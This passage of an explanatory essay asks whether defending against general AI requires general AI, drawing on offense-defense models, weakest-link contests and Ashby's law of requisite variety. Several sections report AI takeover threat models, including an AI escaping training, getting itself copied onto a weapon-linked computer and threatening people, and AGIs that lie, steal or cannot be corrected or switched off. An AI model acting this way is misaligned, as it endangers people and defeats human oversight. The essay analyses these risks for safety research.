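# Does defense against general AI need general AI? The argument from the breadth of the attack surface

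## What the argument says

People who work on AI risk often ask whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Part of that question is what kind of AI the defenders need. A company or a government could protect itself with many single-purpose tools, such as a scanner for malicious software, a filter for fraudulent email, and a program that checks orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. Some people doubt that these tools could hold out against one AI system that is competent at almost everything. Their reasoning, the breadth argument, has four premises.

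1. There are many domains of attack, and success in one of them can be enough.
2. A general attacker can search all of these domains for weaknesses and combine what it finds.
3. Narrow tools cover only the domains their makers foresaw, and they leave gaps between them.
4. No fixed set of tools can close those gaps as fast as the attacker finds them.

Conclusion: defense needs a system as general as the attacker.

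A domain here is a field of attack with its own skills and defenses, such as software, biology or persuasion. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to do harm. Programmers use the term for a single program or network, but in the breadth argument it covers every domain. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain, however well it performs there. General AI is competent across most domains and can take on tasks it was not built for. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself. The attacker in the second premise is usually an agent or a person using one.

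The line between narrow and general AI is less clear than these definitions suggest, because generality comes in degrees and is uneven across tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. It notes that developers frequently adapt such models to domain-specific applications. A defensive tool that does only one job may therefore still contain a general model. The report also calls the abilities of the leading systems "jagged", since early in 2026 a system could answer expert-level science questions and still fail to count the objects in a picture.

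A hypothetical case shows how the premises fit together. A company runs three narrow tools: one scans its computers for malicious software, one filters email for fraud, and one holds any payment above a set limit. An attacker clones the finance director's voice, phones a clerk and persuades her to reset a password. The attacker then logs in and makes several payments, each just under the limit. Every tool worked as intended, but no malicious software ran, no fraudulent email arrived, and no payment was large enough to be held. The attacker got through the seams, which are the gaps between what the tools cover. The sequence from the phone call to the last payment is an attack chain, and it required skill in persuasion and some knowledge of banking.

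A human criminal could do all this, but the second premise depends on AI making such combinations easy. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, suggest that one motivated person with AI assistance could accomplish what used to take teams of experts and significant resources. They also think that different risks increase one another, so isolated safety measures often fall short. This is close to the third premise.

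The company can buy a fourth tool, one that checks voices on the telephone. The fourth premise is about how long that takes. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* describes the delay in the case of software: developers must fix the flaw and publish the update, and then every user must install it. This can take months, and an attacker can use the flaw throughout. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, accepts much of what the breadth argument assumes. It holds that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders must find them all, and that nobody can prepare for technologies that only a far smarter system could invent. But it concludes that people should not build such AI in the first place. The premises therefore support building general AI for defense only if one adds that general attackers are coming anyway.

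### What it costs to attack and to defend

The argument is about the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to stop the attack. The Course Correct, an essay series on misconceptions about this idea, writes the balance as a ratio with the attacker's resources first. If an invasion takes three times the resources needed to repel it, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. A balance of 1:2 favors offense. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars have argued over it since the 1970s.

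The essay's main claim is that the balance between offense and defense is specific to one attacker with one objective against one defender. An army that faces a ratio of 3:1 when it tries to seize half of a country might face 1:1 when it tries to seize the whole, because the defenders would have to spread out more. This matters for the breadth argument because a defender with many domains to protect has at least as many balances, and an attacker who is free to choose will attack where the balance is worst for the defender. The defender could therefore be vulnerable even if the average balance favored defense.

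Strengthening one defense can even weaken another. In the essay's example, an imaginary country builds impenetrable walls along its borders to keep out one neighbor's army. A second neighbor has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, a fear the walls remove.

### Which reply denies which premise

People who trust in layered defense, several defenses in sequence on one route, deny that success at one point is enough, because the attacker still has to overcome the rest. Those who think offense is itself narrow in the areas that matter most deny the second premise, because they think a general attacker gains little by searching and combining across domains. The reply to the third premise is that some harms have a chokepoint, a step that every route to the harm must pass through, so a narrow tool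 placed there also covers routes its makers never thought of. Advocates of specialized services that work together answer the fourth premise by saying that the set of tools need not stay fixed, because the services can help build new ones as gaps appear.

### Where the saying about luck comes from

Most people who encounter the breadth argument have already heard a version of its first premise in the saying, which comes from a bombing, that the attacker has to be lucky only once.

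Early on 12 October 1984 a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and most of her cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party conference. In *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton*, published in the *Financial Times* the next day, Riddell, Brown and Wood (1984) reported at least three dead and 30 injured. Thatcher was unhurt. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber had hidden the device in room 629 with a long time-fuse 24 days earlier. The Provisional IRA, the paramilitary group that was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, claimed responsibility on the day of the explosion. It conceded that it had been unlucky, then added, "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always." TheJournal.ie quotes these words, as does Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in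 Brighton*, an article in the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*.

The IRA's threat was that it could keep trying against one kind of target, which doesn't require an attacker to have many different skills.

Computer scientists had described a more technical version of the problem before then. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on keeping stored information from unauthorized use, Saltzer and Schroeder attributed part of the difficulty to the requirement being negative, meaning that the designer has to prevent every unauthorized action. Running a system makes it fairly easy to show that it does something it should, but showing that it can do nothing else is much harder.

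In *Why Information Security is Hard*, a talk given in December 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson put numbers on the attacker's advantage. He recalls in *Security Economics* that some people credit the talk with the birth of a new discipline. In the talk, he supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. In his example, Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer, and he can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the benefit of 10 million hours of testing a year.

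The expected number of bugs a tester finds is roughly the number of bugs times the hours of testing, divided by the average time to find one. For Paddy, that is a million bugs times 1,000 hours a year, divided by a billion hours, or one bug a year. Anderson gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. This seems to be a slip, since the same formula gives Brian about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The slip favors the defender, so it doesn't undermine Anderson's point. Even on Anderson's figures, Brian needs ten years to find Paddy's first bug, and by then Paddy has found nine more.

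Anderson considered three ways the defender's disadvantage might be reduced. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to help him, but attacking still takes far less effort than Brian's defense. A single fix might remove a whole class of bugs. Designers might also make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make life harder for the developers whom software companies want to attract. He compared defending a modern information system to defending the Wild West, where outlaws "can strike anywhere" and the lawmen have to defend everywhere.

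Paddy and Brian do the same kind of work on the same product, though. Paddy wins because there are so many bugs, and he needs no skill that Brian lacks. Anderson's example therefore supports the idea that one weakness can be enough for an attacker, but it doesn't show whether an attacker with broad skills beats a defender with narrow ones.

The phrase "defender's dilemma" was in print by 2002, in *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press handbook by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, whom RCPmag's *Baking in Security* (2002) describes as two of Microsoft's own security gurus. O'Reilly's table of contents for the December 2002 edition divides the dilemma into four principles. The defender must defend all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can defend only against known attacks, while the attacker can probe for unknown vulnerabilities. The defender must always be vigilant,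 while the attacker can strike at will. The defender must play by the rules, while the attacker can play dirty. The first principle is the first premise of the breadth argument applied to a single program, and the second anticipates the third premise.

In *Writing Secure Code*, an IEEE review of the book, the reviewer took the principle about known attacks as a sign that Howard and LeBlanc lacked a design basis, a statement of what the system must withstand. The reviewer also questioned the point about playing by the rules, asking what rules those were.

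For *The Defender's Dilemma*, a study for the research organization RAND, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers, the people in charge of protecting a company's data. They found a general feeling that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. Libicki, Ablon and Webb's own explanation was that defenders rarely leave a known hole open for long, so a hacker's success often depends on a hole that is unknown or that nobody is watching. This explanation concerns what defenders fail to notice, which makes it closer to the breadth argument than the IRA's remark about luck. The version of that remark now common in the security industry is that defenders must be right all the time and the attacker just once, which Security Magazine quotes in order to reject it.

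### What "general" could mean

None of these older versions requires a general defender. The breadth argument adds that requirement, and people use "general" to mean at least three different things.

"General" can mean having broad knowledge. A system that is general in this sense has enough knowledge of software, biology, finance and human weakness to recognize an attack that involves any or several of them. It can still be quite passive, like a language model that answers expert questions in every field when asked but has no access to any other system.

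It can also mean the ability to adapt to attacks that the system's makers did not foresee. This ability does not require breadth. Libicki and colleagues describe a shift in security products from tools that only match the signatures of known attacks to tools that look for suspicious behavior. The newer tools may catch an attack that nobody has seen before, if it makes a computer behave oddly, even though they have no information about anything outside their own network.

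It can also mean autonomous action, where the system decides on steps and carries them out without waiting for a person to approve each one. Even very narrow software can have a little of this autonomy. A program that cuts an infected computer off from the network within a second acts on its own, though it can do only that one thing.

Different premises support the need for each of these abilities. If attackers can combine weaknesses from many domains, someone on the defending side has to understand many domains. If the dangerous gaps are the ones that toolmakers did not foresee, the defense has to adapt. The need for autonomous action follows from the speed of attacks, because a person who must approve every step may be too slow. At full strength, the conclusion is that one system must have all three abilities. A defender might instead try to get them from separate sources, for example breadth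 from a general model that only gives advice, and fast action from narrow programs with fixed permissions. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that this arrangement is enough.

What the defender needs also depends on the attacker, since the conclusion is only that the defender needs a system "as general as the attacker". The lone attacker Grey and Segerie describe gets broad knowledge from an AI system but may still personally choose the target and carry out many of the steps. The defense has to match that breadth, but human defenders may have time to make the decisions. An AI agent that plans and carries out the whole attack by itself leaves them much less time.

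## The case that defense must be as general as attack

People who make the strongest form of the breadth argument are usually worried about an AI that tries to take control of the world, or a person who uses AI to kill huge numbers of people. Offense has often won in the past because defenders had to guard every weak point, as otto.barten and Martin (2025) write in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*.

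Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if people keep building it as they do now, adds that defenders would get no second try, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. A company that loses money to fraud, by contrast, can find the gap and close it. If AI also speeds up science, new kinds of attack could appear faster than anyone can study them. Defenders would then have to get every domain right the first time, including domains that don't exist yet. Someone who believes this will doubt that tools made for known threats are enough, and will want a defender that can work in any field the attacker can.

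### How small risks add up

Suppose that there are k domains and that the defense of each one fails with probability p over some period, such as a year. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that a failure in one domain makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Each domain holds with probability 1 - p, and all of them hold with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

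1 - (1 - p)^k.

With 50 domains, each 99% reliable, the chance that every defense holds is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is 39.5%. To reduce that to 1%, the defender needs (1 - p)^50 = 0.99, where p is the chance that any one defense fails. Each defense must then be about 99.98% reliable, failing only about one time in 5,000 instead of one time in 100.

| Number of domains | Chance of at least one failure if each is 99% reliable | Reliability each needs for a 1% chance overall |
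|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.90% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.99% |

These figures are an example, but the pattern holds for any small p. If the number of domains doubles, the defender has to halve the failure rate in each domain to keep the overall risk the same. A defender with a fixed budget will find this hard, because the same money has to cover twice as many domains.

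### An attacker who chooses

The formula would suit accidents, but an attacker looks for the weakest defense. If 49 domains are 99.9% reliable and one is only 80% reliable, an attacker who gets one attempt and picks a domain at random succeeds about 0.5% of the time. An attacker who knows which domain is weak succeeds 20% of the time, about 40 times as often.

Economists have studied this problem since *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguished two ways to combine separate efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort determines the result for everyone. The standard example is a ring of dikes around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough. The weakest-link rule applies to a defender with many domains, and the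 best-shot rule applies to the attacker.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a contest between two such players on several fronts. They found that with enough fronts the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if defense has the advantage on each one. Sometimes the defender's best choice is to surrender without spending anything.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the model mathematically and tested it in a laboratory. Both players decide at the same time how much to spend on each target. The defender's chance of holding a target equals the defender's share of the total spending on it. The defender gets a prize for holding all the targets, the attacker gets a prize for breaking at least one, and both lose whatever they spent.

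Let n be the number of targets, v_D the value to the defender of holding them all, and v_A the value to the attacker of taking at least one. If v_D is less than (n - 1) times v_A, the defender's expected gain is zero. With 50 targets, the defender can therefore expect a gain only if v_D is more than 49 times v_A. At exactly 49 times, the defender holds each target with 98% probability, but the chance of holding all 50 is only about 36%.

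In the experiment, 96 undergraduates at Purdue University played with four targets. The defender's prize was 200 units of play money and the attacker's was 40 or 80. In theory, when the attacker's prize is 40, the defender should spend five times as much as the attacker on each target and still hold all four slightly less than half the time. When it is 80, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, and the defender should spend nothing in 17% of games. Roughly as predicted, attackers spent more and won more often when their prize was larger, while defenders spent less. But attackers struck at most one target more than half the time, although in theory they should have spread their spending over all four. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one success is enough.

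*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) analyzes a contest in which the side with more force at a target always wins there. It finds that if losing any single target is fatal to the defender, the attacker's best strategy is to strike at most one target, chosen at random, while the defender has to be ready at all of them. An attack can therefore be confined to one domain and still require a broad defense, as long as the defender cannot tell which domain will be attacked.

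These models are about how much defenders must spend, and in them, money can go to any target. They don't show that one system must do all the defending. Fifty narrow tools would protect fifty domains just as well if each were reliable enough. The conclusion that the defender must be general also requires the claim that nobody can list the domains in advance or build a good enough tool for each. The usual theoretical support for that claim is Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces.

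### One domain may be enough for a takeover

otto.barten and Martin apply the weakest-link idea to AI takeover in what they call the single domain theorem. If offense can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, the whole defense fails however strong it is elsewhere. They present this as a limit on layered defense, which they call the "Swiss cheese" model. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It then fires the weapon and threatens to fire again unless people obey.

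The theorem is true almost by definition, since it covers only domains where a win is enough for a takeover. It is unclear whether any such domains exist. The two authors admit that they don't know how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain to take over, though they find it plausible that making an extremely deadly biological weapon would be enough. Their table of domains, which they call speculative, lists biology as already strongly favoring offense.

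They also think that a general defender would be at a disadvantage. An AI that reliably did what its owners wanted would have to obey the law, because the owners would be liable for its actions, while the attacker could break into servers, steal money and hire people to do its work. A private security company's AI could do little outside its clients' computers. A police AI could act only after someone broke the law, and only in one country. A military AI could go further, but other countries might treat its actions as acts of war. The defender would have some advantages too, such as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

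Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for general AI), is more pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, and the good AGIs may lack the resources they need. People may also not trust them enough to let them act. A defender would also have to prevent bad AGIs from arising in the first place. In a comment on Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI, Max Ra similarly writes that an out-of-control AGI can lie, steal and start pandemics, and doesn't have to coordinate different human actors.

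Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He sees three options that might, though he thinks none is likely to happen. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. They could let friendly AGIs defend the world and give up the power to correct them or switch them off. Or they could build an enormous defense system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe.

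### Why a safe tool might be too weak

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much a safe system could do. He expects that once one developer has AI capable of destroying the world, several others will have it within about two years, and that someone will then use it carelessly or maliciously. He sees only one remedy, a pivotal act, which is an action that prevents everyone else from building such an AI. His usual example is using an AI to destroy all the world's advanced AI chips. He uses it to show roughly how much power the task requires, not as a recommendation.

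Yudkowsky argues that if a weak, harmless system were enough for a pivotal act, people could probably find a way to do the same thing without it, and so far they can't. He also argues that a system that can do what its makers cannot must have abilities that would be dangerous if its goals were wrong, and concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts. This is a claim about power as well as generality, since a very narrow tool could still be dangerous. But he thinks powerful abilities also spread beyond the task people want them for. For example, nobody could build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill.

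In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about what happens once AGI spreads beyond the first laboratories to build it than about those laboratories themselves. He thinks that some of the people in charge there would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

One reply to this argument is that defense could come from many AI systems instead of a single decisive act. If most AI systems did what people wanted, they could write safer software, enforce laws, run factories and help armies defend themselves. They might then be able to defend against a smaller group with dangerous AI. But equal ability wouldn't be enough to protect the larger group if attacking were much easier than defending, so this reply still depends on the offense-defense balance in each domain.

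### Teaching defenders to attack

Some people accept that attackers have the advantage and conclude that defenders should build more capable AI. One version of this hope is that "good AI" will stop "bad AI", an idea that otto.barten and Martin associate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. This idea does not specify how general the good AI would have to be.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, make a more specific proposal for software. They argue that for more than a decade, a shortage of skilled people has held attackers back. A sophisticated attack could take months of expert work, so criminals reserved it for a few valuable targets and used cruder automated tools on the rest. An AI agent can adapt its attack to each of thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and it doesn't matter if most attempts fail. Suppose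 an agent tries to break into 5,000 systems, with a 0.1% chance of success on each. On average it will succeed five times. The formula for many domains, with k now the number of targets, gives a 99.3% chance of at least one success, even if all the attacks belong to a single domain.

Developers already try to prevent misuse by filtering training data, training models to refuse harmful requests, blocking dangerous outputs and restricting access. Zhuo and colleagues think that none of this stops an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and modify. They therefore want defenders to have agents that can attack, which would reveal the weaknesses criminals are most likely to exploit.

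Under their plan, developers would keep these agents inside cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real systems, and record everything the agents do. They would use the records to produce software fixes and tests, and to train specialized agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. They would release only the specialized agents.

Zhuo and colleagues also respond to the objection that criminals might not trust unreliable AI agents with real attacks. They point out that many successful tools, including kits for making fraudulent emails and websites, were unreliable at first and still made money. Attackers can also benefit without automating everything.

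The proposal only partly supports the breadth argument. A hacking agent has to adapt to unfamiliar systems and carry out many steps on its own, but it doesn't need expertise in biology or finance. The agents that would protect the public are also narrow by design, although a more dangerous system helps train them. If Yudkowsky is right that abilities spread, the separation between them may not last, because an agent that can diagnose a flaw is part of the way to exploiting it. Zhuo and colleagues expect it to be hard to keep expert hacking ability away from criminals, and they doubt that training a model to behave safely would be enough.

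### Build the defender or prevent the attacker

These sources agree about the attacker's advantage but reach conflicting conclusions. Zhuo and colleagues consider AI-driven cyberattacks inevitable, which makes refusing to build capable defenders look like giving up. Byrnes doubts that capable defenders would win, and PauseAI wants to prevent the attacker from existing.

Seth Herd explains in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* why a world with many obedient AGIs might still end badly. He compares it to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. If the AGIs can improve themselves, "the first to attack, probably wins", because it can hide while it builds up its intelligence and weapons. In a comment on the post by otto.barten and Martin, Herd wrote that the only strategy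 likely to work in the long term is to stop AGI from spreading or to have someone benevolent take over. He thinks defensive measures might gain months or years.

The breadth argument can't settle this disagreement. If it is right, narrow defenders would lose to a general attacker, but general defenders might lose too. Someone who wants to build general defenders must also show that they would be strong enough, that people would let them act, and that attackers would arrive even if the defenders' own developers held back.

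### Where the case is weakest

The figure of 39.5% is right only if the domains fail independently. Otherwise, with 50 domains that each fail 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 1%, if they always fail together, to 50%, if no two ever fail in the same period. Real domains share staff, suppliers and computer systems, so one flaw can defeat several defenses at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For a given failure rate in each domain, such links mean that fewer periods have any failure, but the damage is greater in those that do.

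A defender can even benefit from linking defenses. In one of Kovenock and Roberson's solutions for the contest without luck, the defender picks a random level of force and puts the same level on every target. An attacker who is too weak to win at one target would gain nothing by using the same force on another. The risk then stops growing with the number of targets, although the defender still has to put force on every one.

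The argument also assumes that winning in any one domain is enough for catastrophe. If this is true of only three domains out of 50, and defense in each is 99% reliable, the chance of a catastrophic failure is about 3% rather than 39.5%. Even in the takeover example from otto.barten and Martin, the AI has to escape, persuade a person and gain control of a weapon, and defenders could stop it at any of these steps. Breaking in may also achieve little by itself. The security essay *The worst truism in information security* gives the example of hashing passwords, or storing them in scrambled form, so that a thief who gets the file gains less from it.

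Finally, the formula gives each domain only one line of defense. If each of the 50 domains has two, each 99% reliable and able to stop an attack alone, and they fail independently, both fail only one time in 10,000. The chance of losing at least one domain then drops from 39.5% to about 0.5%. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, the defender also does better when the attacker has to defeat several targets to bring down one network. With 50 separate targets, the defender has to value complete safety at more than 50 times the attacker's prize to come out ahead. If each target has a backup that the attacker must also defeat, the threshold falls to 25 times. A second defense helps less the more it resembles the first, since a trick that defeats both leaves the defender no better off than with one.

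## Ashby's law of requisite variety and what it proves

The contest models measure defense in money, which a defender can divide among any number of tools. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby instead counted the different responses available to a defender. He set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a 1956 textbook on control in machines and living things. Variety was his term for the number of distinct possibilities, such as the number of different attacks or responses.

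Ashby studied regulation, which means keeping something important within safe limits despite disturbances. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and a defender does it too if attacks count as disturbances.

### Ashby's game

Two players, D for the disturbance and R for the regulator, play on a table of letters. D picks a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wins if that letter is the target, for example a.

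| D's choice | R picks α | R picks β | R picks γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table, R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, but R needs all three columns to do it.

The law concerns tables with more rows than columns. It holds when no letter appears twice in the same column, which means that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. If R always picks the same column, there are as many outcomes as rows. R can get the same letter in two rows only by switching columns, so with c columns it can get the same letter in at most c rows. A table with r rows must therefore produce at least r/c different outcomes.

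Suppose there are 64 possible attacks and the defender has 8 responses. However well the defender chooses, the attacks will lead to at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In logarithms to base 2, 64 attacks have a variety of 6 bits and 8 responses have a variety of 3 bits, so the outcomes have at least 6 - 3 = 3 bits. In general,

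V_O ≥ V_D - V_R,

where V_O is the variety of the outcomes, V_D that of the disturbances and V_R that of the responses. In Ashby's words, "variety can destroy variety".

This doesn't determine how many attacks will do damage, which depends on how many of the outcomes are harmless. If only one is harmless, each response can produce it against only one attack, so eight responses stop at most eight attacks and at least 56 succeed. If eight outcomes are harmless, the law allows the defender to stop all 64 attacks.

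Ashby points out that the law is a theorem about tables and doesn't depend on experiment, so no new invention can overturn it. The law gives only the minimum variety that R needs. The proof assumes that R knows D's move and that the outcomes are arranged in the table as favorably for R as possible. In another of Ashby's tables, R has four responses to five disturbances but can never get the outcome c, because c isn't in the table. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) adds that responses must also match disturbances in scale. A general AI could therefore have enough responses to satisfy the law and still lose.

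### When one response stops many attacks

The assumption that no outcome appears twice in a column is important for defense. One of Ashby's exercises shows that without it, a regulator can need fewer responses than there are disturbances. A butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar has whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes with just two drinks, gin for Mrs. B and sherry for either man. The whisky gives him a third possible response, but none of these guests drinks it.

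A defender can be in the same position as the butler. If a company keeps its records on a computer with no network connection, 64 different attacks over the network all leave the records unaffected, so one response is enough. The assumption cannot hold for 64 attacks if the table records only whether each attack succeeded, because there are only two possible outcomes for 64 rows.

Ashby allowed for this with a more general version of the law. If each outcome appears k times in every column where it appears at all, the minimum falls to

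V_O ≥ V_D - log k - V_R.

With 64 attacks, 8 responses and k = 8, the minimum is 6 - 3 - 3 = 0 bits, so all 64 attacks could have the same outcome. There are still 8 responses, but each can now give the same result against 8 attacks.

Heylighen and Joslyn's Principia Cybernetica page *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of reduction buffering. They say that a stronger version of the law that people often quote, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

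The bacterium is a good counterexample to the stronger version of the law, but a poor model for preventing a catastrophe, because a species of bacteria can survive the deaths of many individuals, whereas the defender in the extreme scenarios must not lose even once. Heylighen and Joslyn also recommend as much variety as possible, because the disturbances a system might face are unlimited. Someone who believes that AI will keep inventing new kinds of attack could accept their correction and still want a very versatile defender.

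Ashby distinguished two extreme ways to block a disturbance. A tortoise's shell protects it so well that it hardly feels many kinds of blows and bites. A fencer without armor has to watch the opponent, predict each attack and parry it. The strict version of the law fits the fencer much better than the tortoise. Some real defenses work more like the shell, such as physical login keys and better indoor ventilation against airborne disease.

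### Why information matters as much as responses

Having eight responses is no help if the defender picks among them at random. Ashby proved a second version of the law that takes account of this, using entropy, a measure of average uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) - H(R).

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome, H(D) the uncertainty about the disturbance, and H(R) the uncertainty about the response. H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way.

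The proof needs a version of the assumption about columns, namely that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H_R(E) ≥ H_R(D). The uncertainty about D and R together is H(D) + H_D(R), which also equals H(R) + H_R(D). By the assumption, this is at most H(R) + H_R(E), the uncertainty about R and E together, which is at most H(R) + H(E). Therefore H(D) + H_D(R) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the inequality.

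Suppose again that there are 64 equally likely attacks, and that the defender uses eight responses equally often. If the defender identifies each attack and has a fixed response to it, H_D(R) is zero and the minimum is 6 - 3 = 3 bits, as before. If the defender can tell only which half of the list an attack comes from, and picks at random among four responses reserved for that half, H_D(R) is 2 bits and the minimum rises to 6 + 2 - 3 = 5 bits. The defender still has eight responses, but chooses among them using only one bit of information about the attack.

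Ashby therefore concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He compared this to Shannon's result that the noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited by the amount of information the channel can carry.

In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, and each can send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million that complete regulation would require. A cleverer general would have the same problem, because he would receive no more information. Similarly, replacing a narrow defensive tool with a general AI may achieve little if both receive the same few warnings.

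### From the law to a general defender

The argument from Ashby's law to general AI seems to go like this. A defender is a regulator, attacks are the disturbances it faces, and a regulator needs as much variety as its disturbances. A general attacker can produce an enormous variety of attacks in every domain. No collection of narrow tools has that much variety, so only a general AI can defend against such an attacker.

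The second step relies on the stronger version of the law, which is false for defenses that stop many attacks at once. The last step is also flawed, because separate tools can have a lot of variety together. Suppose an attacker can choose one of eight attacks in each of four domains and launch all four together. There are 8^4 = 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. Four tools with eight responses each also have 4,096 response combinations, although each tool contributes only 3 bits. Ashby's formulation allows both the disturbance and the response to have many parts, so the law doesn't require one system to handle all of them.

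Ashby thought that a large regulator would probably have to consist of separate parts for anyone to design it in a reasonable time. He considered a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, which can be set in about 10^70 ways. If each input affects only its own part, the designer can find the right values one part at a time, in at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials.

That method works only when the parts are separate. In the cloned-voice example, one tool checked the payments without information about the telephone call or the password reset, and each payment looked ordinary by itself. Four tools that can handle four simultaneous attacks may still miss a single attack that is recognizable only when its steps are seen together.

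### Reducing the variety first

A defender can also reduce the number of attacks that need a response. This is one use of attenuation, a term associated with Stafford Beer, who applied Ashby's law to organizations. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes Beer's Viable System Model as combining layers of attenuation, which reduce the variety managers face, and amplification, which increases the variety of their own actions.

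If 56 of the 64 attacks exploit an old program, a company can remove the program and prepare a separate response to each of the other eight. Eight responses may then be enough even under Ashby's strictest assumption, because the company has fewer attacks to handle, although its defense is no more general than before.

Attenuation is riskier when it reduces only the information about attacks. A manager who can't read 1,000 alerts a day might ask for the ten most important. The number of attacks stays the same, and the manager will never learn about an attack that appears only in the other 990 alerts. Beer's model includes a separate channel that carries severe warnings past the usual layers of management to the people in charge. This channel can help only if a person or program recognizes that a warning is severe.

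### Choosing a response to something new

That need for recognition is the best reason to think the law supports the breadth argument. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, what it can do, from its effective variety, what it will actually do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but never run at full power because of its settings. Similarly, the company's payment tool in the cloned-voice case could hold a payment, but its rule applied only to payments above a limit.

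The essay *There is no escape from Ashby's Law* explains why such failures are common in software. A program that balances a pole by moving it forward and back won't keep it upright if the pole can also fall sideways, because the program has no model of that movement. Designers can't foresee every state a large computer system will enter, especially after other people change it. When the automatic controls fail, engineers can usually work out what happened and fix it, because they can revise their understanding of the system.

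The engineers in this example are adaptable, but they don't need expertise in biology or finance. They also step in after the automatic controls have failed, when there may already be damage. Ashby compared a timely regulator to a mouse that gets into its hole before the cat's claws strike. Where people are too slow, something else has to do the adapting, and AI is an obvious candidate. The law doesn't determine whether one general system should do this or several specialized services could do it together.

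An intelligent opponent makes the problem harder. The version of the law that counts outcomes applies whichever row D picks, but the entropy version describes averages. If one attack out of 64 accounts for 99% of attempts and the others share the remaining 1% equally, the uncertainty about the next attack is about 0.14 bits, so the entropy version requires very little variety in the defender's responses. But a defender who prepared only for the common attack would lose to anyone who noticed and used one of the other 63.

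Ashby's advice on very large systems has the same weakness. When a regulator seems to face too many disturbances, he suggests looking for a constraint, a pattern that makes their variety smaller than it appears. For example, if every fraud so far has arrived by email, a company might put all its effort into checking email. A criminal can break that pattern by telephoning instead. A constraint is more reliable if it comes from something every attacker has to do.

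### How people apply the law to AI

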